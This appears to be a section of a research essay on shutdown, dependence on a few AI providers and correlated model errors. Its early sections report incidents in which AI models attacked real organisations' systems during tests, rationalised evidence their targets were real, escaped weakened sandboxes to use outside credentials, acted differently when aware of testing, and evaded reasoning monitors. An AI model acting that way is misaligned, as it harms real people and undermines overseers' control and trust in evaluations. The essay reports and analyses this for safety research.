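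The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

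In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised that judgement. Its researchers now believed the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The researchers reran the models from points in the original records, sometimes with the evidence altered, to see what would have changed their behaviour.

The results varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it continued the attack in all four runs. An internal research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic first took this as an encouraging sign, but the model carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Stronger hints that the systems were real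 made little difference, and it stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

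These findings weaken the off-switch game's assumption that the human knows whether an action is harmful. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. A person who relied on the same reasoning might also have let the attack go ahead. Such mistakes raise *e* in the example, even though the switch works.

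A mistaken belief about the internet connection doesn't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

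Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that the models coordinated with other agents, hid what they did or pursued goals beyond the task. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for the kind of system Soares and colleagues worried about, one that resists shutdown because being shut down would keep it from reaching its goal. They are better evidence that a capable model can treat a restriction as one more obstacle to completing its task. Tests of hacking ability are more likely than most work to prompt this behaviour, since they instruct the model to break into something.

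Anthropic then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant, but it bore most of that cost itself. Pausing a model that thousands of other organisations use would also affect those organisations.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Accidents don't show how often models misbehave, so Anthropic built a test to measure the rate. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They gave the sandboxes deliberate weaknesses and placed something useful outside. A stronger sandbox surrounded each weak one, so nothing real was at risk.

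The newest models misbehaved much less than their predecessors. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable claim to permission. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) gives rates for the last and most serious category: 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But those newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

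Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action before it ran, the most serious kind of misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

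Instructions are a weak point, however, when a model has many users, because each company that builds a product on it writes its own. The provider can't ensure that 10,000 customers all describe their sandboxes properly.

The models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In separate audits, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is so large that some of it is probably real improvement. But we don't know how much would carry over to ordinary use, and Anthropic hasn't fully established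 why the newer models do better.

### When people can't afford to stop

Suppose the first problem is solved, and the robot in the off-switch game always waits for the human and obeys. In the published game, stopping the robot causes no loss. The following extension, which is not part of that game and uses invented numbers, illustrates what happens when people depend on the system.

The action is still worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human still knows which. But the system now also does work that people need, and switching it off costs them 25. When the action is bad, the human can accept a loss of 20 or impose a loss of 25. A sensible human accepts the 20, so the system is never stopped. The average result is

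0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

This is the same result the robot achieved by ignoring the human. Dependence has removed all the benefit of control, even though the switch works, the system obeys and the human makes no mistake.

The table gives the result for other costs of stopping.

| Cost of stopping the system | What the human does when the action is bad | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | 6 |
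| 5 | Stops it | 4 |
| 10 | Stops it | 2 |
| 15 | Stops it | 0 |
| 25 | Lets it continue | −2 |

Each extra unit of cost lowers the value of having the system by 0.4, because the human has to stop it 40% of the time. At a cost of 15, the human still uses the switch, but having the system is worth no more than never having had it. Between 15 and 20, it is worth less, even though the human would still stop every bad action. People who have come to depend on the system can't get back to zero, because giving it up would now mean a loss of 25. They may therefore be right to keep it even if they regret adopting it.

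The calculation changes if the harm continues. Suppose the bad action causes a loss of 20 every month, while stopping it causes a single loss of 25. Over two months, continuing would cause a loss of 40, so stopping is better. But if the people in charge look only one month ahead, they will compare 20 with 25 every month and never stop. Managers who have to keep a service running until the end of the quarter may reason similarly.

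The harm from leaving a faulty system running grows with its number of users, so having more users doesn't necessarily make stopping it harder. Stopping is harder to justify when the fault hurts a few users but a shutdown affects them all. Suppose a model has a million users and gives dangerous advice to one in 1,000, at an average cost of €500 each, or €500,000 in total. If withdrawing the model costs every user just €1, the total is €1 million, so leaving it in place is cheaper on a simple comparison of totals. The cost of a shutdown can also grow faster than the number of users, as it can with other simultaneous failures. Smaller, separate systems would let people withdraw the faulty one without disturbing the rest.

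### A model that users wanted back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and gave users no transition period. Many protested. Some had built work routines around the old model, and others treated it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

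The resistance to the model's removal came entirely from users, not from the model, even though a replacement that OpenAI considered better was available immediately. The replacement did the same tasks, but some people didn't find it equivalent, and tests of ability wouldn't have revealed the difference.

GPT-4o is the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn that April. Warmth and agreement may help create attachment, so a tendency that makes a model's advice less reliable could also make the model harder to withdraw. But OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to a fault, and might have resisted the protest if safety had been the reason, so the episode doesn't show that protest would keep a dangerous model in service. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept their access in August, so the withdrawal mostly affected individuals.

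### Forced replacement

The US Defense Department had to plan for replacing Claude after Anthropic refused to let the department use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court.

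The six months are a rough indication of *s*, the time needed to switch, for a large institution that had built Claude into its work, including on classified networks. The indication is only rough because a deadline set in a political dispute may be longer or shorter than the work requires. But even a government that wanted to drop a supplier judged that some agencies couldn't do so immediately.

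The delay was tolerable because Claude still worked. It would have been much harder to accept if the model had had a serious fault. A supplier can also end the relationship, so an institution that depends on a model has given some control over its work to whoever can withdraw that model.

Customers aren't guaranteed time to replace a model before they lose access to it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026, after a US government directive on export controls, and that Anthropic was working to restore it. Customers who had moved important work to either model would have needed another one immediately. Many could presumably return to an older Claude model, so this would be milder than losing the provider altogether.

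### Lowering the cost of stopping

The problem comes from the loss of 25, so the remedy is to reduce that loss before anything goes wrong. One way is partial shutdown, which removes the dangerous function and leaves the rest running. If a company's payment agent becomes faulty, the company could withdraw the agent's permission to send money but let it keep preparing payments for a person to approve. Suppose the extra work adds a loss of 4, and 2 of the original 20 in harm remains. The human will choose this total loss of 6 over a loss of 20 or 25, and the average result rises from −2 to 3.6.

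Partial shutdown works only if people know which function is faulty and can separate it from the others. That is plausible for a permission to send payments, but much less so for the broad misalignment that can follow narrow training, because it may affect every subject the model deals with.

American legislators have proposed making some of this compulsory. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Slowing a model could preserve its most urgent uses, provided the developer can tell which they are. But a shutdown could still do too much harm to be practical if customers have no fallback, which the bill as described doesn't address. The bill would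 also require developers to report serious incidents, but not those that occur in structured testing, so this requirement might not have covered the Hugging Face incident that the bill's sponsors cited.

For the most severe alerts in its own research systems, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The rule is sensible for a research run, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. If it were applied to a model that hospitals and payment companies use, a false alarm would cause an outage.

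Staff who can still do some of the system's work by hand can also reduce the loss from a shutdown, even if they can't replace the whole system. If they can do the most urgent third of the work, and that third accounts for 80% of the loss, the loss falls from 25 to 5. The haulage company saved its planners' salaries by letting them go, but it also lost this protection. Keeping a few planners, and having them plan a day's routes by hand every month, would have preserved some of it.

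People who still do the work are also better judges of it. In the original game, where stopping causes no losses, a supervisor who chooses wrongly 30% of the time reduces the value of waiting from 6 to 1.8. Someone who hasn't set a drug dose in five years may not notice that the system's doses are wrong. The loss of skill can therefore make a shutdown both more damaging and less likely to happen when it should.

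The other protection is a substitute that users have already tried. If it cuts the loss from stopping the system from 25 to 5, the average result rises from −2 to 4, so the substitute is worth having at any price below 6. Users may still not pay for it. Suppose 100 hospitals share a system, each would lose 0.25 if it were stopped, and preparing a substitute reduces a hospital's loss to 0.05. The total loss falls below 20 only when 26 hospitals have prepared. Until then, a provider that weighs everyone's losses together will leave the faulty system running, and the hospitals that didn't prepare will stay exposed to its faults.

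A hospital that has prepared can at least switch to a substitute on its own, losing 0.05 instead of its 0.2 share of the harm. This assumes that the substitute doesn't have the same fault, as it might if both systems use the same base model.

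## Whether using several different models gives protection

Different AI providers' outages are roughly independent of each other, but their systems' wrong answers are much less so. Advisers often tell companies to spread their AI work over several providers because a substitute from another provider will usually have different weights, which seems to make a shared fault unlikely. This advice assumes independent failures, so it applies better to outages than to wrong answers.

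### Outages and withdrawals

Suppose each of two providers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and a firm can switch between them instantly. If outages are independent, both providers are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud they both use, the firm loses about nine and a half hours a year. That is over ten times as long as with independent outages, but about a ninth as long as with one provider.

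A second provider also helps if the first goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws a model. It would have helped customers who lost access to two Claude models in June 2026, provided they had prepared to switch and the other provider had enough capacity to serve them. Switching is easier when the two models are alike, because the firm has less to change, but similar models may also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

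To be protected, the firm has to be able to do the whole job with either provider. If it uses three providers for three steps of one job, all three have to be working, and the job stops about 3% of the time instead of the 1% it would with a single provider.

A second model helps catch a wrong answer only if it disagrees with the first. If both give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes that answer look more trustworthy.

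### What several models are worth

Suppose a firm averages the estimates of *N* equally good models. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average is 1/*N* of a single model's variance. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they cancel less. The variance is then (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N* of a single model's. Measured by variance, the effective number of independent systems is therefore

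*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If ten models' errors have a correlation *ρ* of 0.68, the ten models are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.5 here.

| Correlation between errors | Three models are worth | Ten models are worth | Upper limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
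| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four small models, built around common misconceptions. The figure of 0.68 is the average correlation between separate runs of the same model. The correlation between different models was 0.40.

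The researchers also had copies of one model trade in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in possible answers and the price serves as a joint forecast. Ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one copy, and forty copies did no better than one. The models were small and are now outdated. The questions also tested misconceptions, so the results may exaggerate how often models err together.

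The formula describes how much averaging reduces error, not the chance that every model fails. If two models each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.40, both fail on 0.41% of cases, about 40 times as often as if they were independent. The second model is still right in about 59% of the cases where the first fails, which makes it a useful check, but this is far below the 99% expected if they were independent.

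### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, and uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with more possible answers, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

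Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but some apparently unrelated models also made nearly identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public explanation for this.

When two models are both wrong, they can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because a good multiple-choice question has a wrong answer that tempts people. If nearly everyone who errs picks that answer, two models can pick it too without having much in common. This makes the figures weaker evidence that the models are built alike, but a user still can't rely on one model to catch the other's mistake when both give the same wrong answer.

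In forecasting, the correlations look even higher. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. That average would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Earlier research put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

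The way Spiro measured error probably exaggerates how alike the models are. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who say 50% every time will have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. The human figures come from a different study, so the comparison between models and humans is rough. All three models are also outdated.

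Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found none beyond a shared movement towards the right answer. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and considerably more accurate than the models.

None of these studies measured how often models fail together in critical work. In a hospital, for example, cases differ from exam questions, and staff may catch errors that would count on a leaderboard. Hospitals may also see more unusual cases than the tests included, and models' failures can overlap more on those.

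### Whether better models are more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 130 models. It compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, to avoid counting copies and closely related models.

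Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy actually match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, a measure that allows for chance gives 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a refined version that also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

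The models in both studies are now outdated, but newer work reaches a similar conclusion. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* compared how seven models traded in 64 invented market situations, after removing the part of each trade that responded to a wrong price. Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, while having the same provider made no clear difference. Averaging any number of these models could at best halve the variance, so they would never reduce it much more than two independent models would. These estimates are uncertain because the study covered only seven models.

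Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a different result in programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and checked which tests each program failed. The strongest models had the most distinctive failures, while weaker ones tended to fail the same tests as one another. The researchers suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak ones share. The studies measure different things, so it is too early to say that better models are always more alike.

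Even where models become more similar as they become more able, joint failures can become rarer. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both are wrong on 10.4% of questions. If their successors are 95% accurate and the correlation rises to 0.7, both are wrong on only 3.6%. But the second model now catches a smaller share of the first model's errors, and the danger is that people will see the better accuracy, rely on the models for more important work and stop checking that work.

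### Where the similarity comes from

Overlapping training data is the most obvious reason different models make the same mistakes. Developers all train on large parts of the public web, so their models learn many of the same facts and misconceptions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. Ghanem argues that a customer who switches vendors gets a model that was trained differently, but usually on the same public data.

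Similar training methods may add to this. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models prefer. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. This is good evidence that preference optimisation makes one model's answers more uniform, but weaker evidence about different providers' models, because each comparison was between runs of a single model.

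Developers may also train their models on the output of other companies' models. Researchers often suggest this as a cause, but these studies didn't measure how much it contributes. Similar designs are another possible cause, but Goel and colleagues looked at models with an alternative design called Mamba and found that changing the design might not add much diversity. They also found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole trend.

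Models can also make errors at the same time because they rely on the same information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulated markets in which traders run by one model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in markets of random traders.

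This happened with all three models, each tested in a separate market, so mixing them might not have helped much. A bank that buys advice from three providers gets little protection if all three look up the same false report.

### Letting several models vote

Long before language models, software engineers addressed this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides each output, so that one team's mistake doesn't change the result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether the mistakes were independent. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

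Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. They generated 69 programs, of which 48 passed the preliminary tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Much of the overlap came from one misunderstanding. Parts of the task involve finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

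Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three programs deciding by majority vote. Of the possible groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, much of the drop in the average came from nearly eliminating the effect of one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all the single programs' failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Voting works well when a fault is peculiar to one program, but it doesn't protect against a fault that most of the voters share.

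Every program from OpenAI's Codex tool that passed the preliminary tests handled all of the million inputs correctly. A buyer who knew this in advance could have used one of those programs and skipped the vote. Using several systems is useful partly because buyers don't know which one will turn out best.

The experiment covered only one task, with models from 2025 and 2026. Nogueira and colleagues covered many more tasks, though mostly with older models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini. In their study, a single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain was only 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. The share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

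Groups from one model nonetheless did better overall, at 94%, probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that had passed a first screening. Adding weaker models for variety can therefore make the overall result worse. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is discouraging for critical systems, where people most want a backup in unusual conditions.

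### AI systems that check other AI systems

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, because people can't read it all. The check is less useful if both models miss the same errors.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Some of this was fair, because similar models were often also accurate, but the tendency remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, though, the small Qwen model was right less often than the Llama model (41% versus 51%).

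This can happen even when a judge doesn't recognise that it is marking a related model. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against each judge's own answers, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake.

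The effect on safety checks can be large even if the checker looks good on average. Suppose one model writes software and another looks for its errors. Nine in ten tasks are easy, and on those the writer makes an error 2% of the time and the checker misses 10% of errors. On the hard tasks, the writer makes an error 42% of the time and the checker misses 60% of errors.

Over all tasks, the writer errs 6% of the time and the checker's average miss rate is 15%. Multiplying them suggests that an error gets through on 0.9% of tasks. The real figure is

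0.9 × 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.42 × 0.60 = 2.7%

In the example, the checker misses 45% of the writer's errors but 15% of errors from other sources, because the writer makes most of its errors on the tasks where the checker is weakest. The ratio of these rates is 3, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the two models fail independently. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio for any pair of systems by planting errors from other sources and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the writer's own. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

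Several AI systems that share a weakness can all approve the same error. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that this makes their agreement a poor sign of reliability. A human reviewer can help, but may lose independence by reading the AI's verdict first. Ghanem therefore suggests that reviewers form their own view before they see it.

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. When Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training, the stronger model gained more if it and its weaker supervisor made different mistakes. This suggests a supervisor is most useful when it has learned things the stronger model hasn't. If models grow more alike, this training may become less effective.

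### Ways to make systems differ

The easiest way to reduce correlation is to change how a single model is used. Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation between runs from 0.85 to 0.54, with a small loss of accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. In programming, though, Nogueira and colleagues found that asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed.

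Using different models usually gives more protection, but how much depends on which models are chosen. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose them in advance. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together. Compression saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two answers with similar patterns take up less space together than two unrelated ones. The researchers adjusted for the length of the answers and the characters in them.

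Models whose answers had less in common by this measure were somewhat less likely to make the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers controlled for this measure. Of all possible groups of five models, the 200 most varied gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

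The method avoids one in ten wrong answers and is easy to apply, since it needs only the models' ordinary answers and no access to their weights. The gain is modest partly because the models varied little, even though they came from 20 providers. The collection included models as recent as GPT-5.6, so the lack of variety isn't limited to older ones.

Developers could also build in differences between models during training. In their work on monoculture-robust learning, Cohen and colleagues analyse two ways to get several models from one dataset. The simpler is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. If a model trained on one part has a 10% chance of being wrong about a certain person, three models trained on separate parts will all be wrong about that person only 0.1% of the time. But each part has to be large enough to train a good model.

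The other way is to train several models on all the data, with new random choices each time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is replicable, meaning that with the same random choices it usually makes the same prediction whichever sample of data it gets. Suppose its predictions about one person match for 99% of pairs of samples, and a single model has a 10% chance of being wrong about that person. Then for at least 90% of samples, the chance that five models are all wrong about the person is at most 0.24%. Replicable methods need much more data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

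Their results are mathematical and cover yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. They leave text generation and models that share pretrained parts to future work. Splitting data would also be hard to arrange between rival providers, because each would have to train without part of the web so that its models made different mistakes from its competitors'.

The most reliable way to get a different kind of check may be to use something other than a language model. For software, Ghanem recommends mathematical proofs that code meets its specification and programs that look for specific kinds of error. A program that detects memory errors wasn't trained on the same web pages as the model that wrote the code, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors. But these methods find only the problems they were designed to find. If a hospital's written rules leave out patients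 with kidney disease, dosing software that gives those patients a dangerous dose can still be proved to follow the rules.

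## How much depends on a few AI systems now, and what rules limit it

Many people use the same few AI models, but the harm from a shared failure would also depend on whether they lost something important and could replace it in time. Most published figures count users, firms or systems. Evidence of critical dependence is scarcer, and much of it comes from finance, where supervisors can ask firms what they rely on.

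### Counting users and counting dependence

A small number of general-purpose models now support applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, affecting billions of people. Of the notable models developed in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Notable models include those that are record-setting, much cited, widely used or expensive.

Because one model serves so many fields, neither its developer nor any regulator can easily find out everything people use it for. A medical regulator might examine a triage product and a bank supervisor might examine a lending product without either knowing that the two share a base model. Not knowing all the uses makes it hard to test the model for them before release, or to predict who would suffer if the provider later withdrew it.

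European Central Bank (ECB) officials now treat this as a matter of financial stability. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". In the same issue, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examines how banks and asset managers use AI. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions could share a risk even when they used AI for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. Even a bank that used no AI could lose money if a model that many of its borrowers relied on failed.

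The study draws on surveys and existing research, so it identifies how trouble could spread but doesn't measure how much to expect. It calls for better data on AI use. About one in five EU companies used some form of AI in 2025, up from about 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported by EconoTimes. In finance, Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites research in which 81% of surveyed firms were adopting AI at some level. A firm can count as a user in such surveys whether it uses AI to approve loans or only to edit meeting minutes.

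A British survey is more useful because it records how important each system is. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Wraight (2026) reports the main results in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, where "high-materiality" systems are the ones that firms rate as most important.

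| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality systems that come from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all AI systems that are high-materiality | 16% | 7% |

The number of high-materiality systems rose, but the number of minor ones rose much faster, so the last row doesn't mean that firms depend on AI less than they did. Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems also rose from 35% to 53%, so the number that firms buy from them must have grown by at least half, assuming the firms in the two surveys are comparable.

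The 2024 survey gives some idea of how concentrated the suppliers of those systems are. CMS's *BoE/FCA* reports that the three most common providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, so the market for models was less concentrated than the market for cloud services. But those figures are two years old and don't show how important each provider's work was. They may also miss a base model inside a product that a firm bought from another supplier. General-purpose and similar "foundation" models made up only 17% of AI uses at the time, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

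Other answers in the 2026 survey are more directly about dependence. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for the ones they build, and 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts. Critical dependence on outside suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40%, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. These are opinions, though from the firms that would have to keep services running. They don't measure how long a firm could manage without a system (*t*) or how long it would need to replace one (*s*).

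Comparable figures for hospitals and public bodies are harder to find. The best evidence from government is still the six months that some American agencies got to stop using Claude, because it gives at least some idea of how long switching takes, which user counts don't.

### The loss of access in June 2026

Britain abruptly lost access to two foreign models that same year, which gave it a reason to find out how much it depends on such models. In June, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was refused.

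The dispute began with a jailbreak that Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told senior officials about. It involved asking a model to read a program's code and find flaws in it. Anthropic replied that rival models could do this too and that people who defend computer systems do it routinely. All the model's users lost access because of a concern about its robustness, including those for whom it was working well.

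Britain has no leading model of its own to fall back on. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent estimate of what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to the most capable ("frontier") models. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was to examine the effects on the economy and security within weeks. The order suggests that ministers had no good estimate, but it isn't evidence that the effects would be severe.

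Such an estimate has to separate inconvenience from dependence. Suppose two million workers each save two hours a week by using frontier models, and an hour of their time is worth £25. Losing the models would cost £100 million a week. If the workers could return to older models that save 80% as much time, the cost would fall to £20 million. Now suppose that a payment company with 50 employees can't operate without one of the models. Its employees add almost nothing to the number of users, but if the company stopped operating, the damage could exceed the value of all that lost time.

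The June episode is strong evidence that a government can suddenly cut off access to a model, even for its allies. It is weaker evidence of critical dependence, since few organisations can have built essential work around such new models. The University of Surrey's researchers recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another and add the loss of frontier AI to their national risk registers. A guarantee would help in a political dispute, but not if the model itself turned out to be faulty and users had to cope without it.

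The British government doesn't plan to build every layer of AI itself, although a national model is the obvious alternative to depending on a few AI systems. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain would do better to become important in parts of the supply chain, and that buyers who settle for less than the best models give up some security, for example in defence.

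### Exit plans under EU law

The EU's main rule on this subject is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology in general, including, as Shelby points out, AI systems that support a financial service.

DORA defines concentration risk as dependence on one critical technology provider, or on several related ones, whose failure or shortfall could endanger a firm's important functions, cause it large losses, or threaten the stability of the EU's financial system. This definition fits a shared base model well but fits correlation risk badly, because two rival developers aren't "related" providers merely because their models make the same mistakes.

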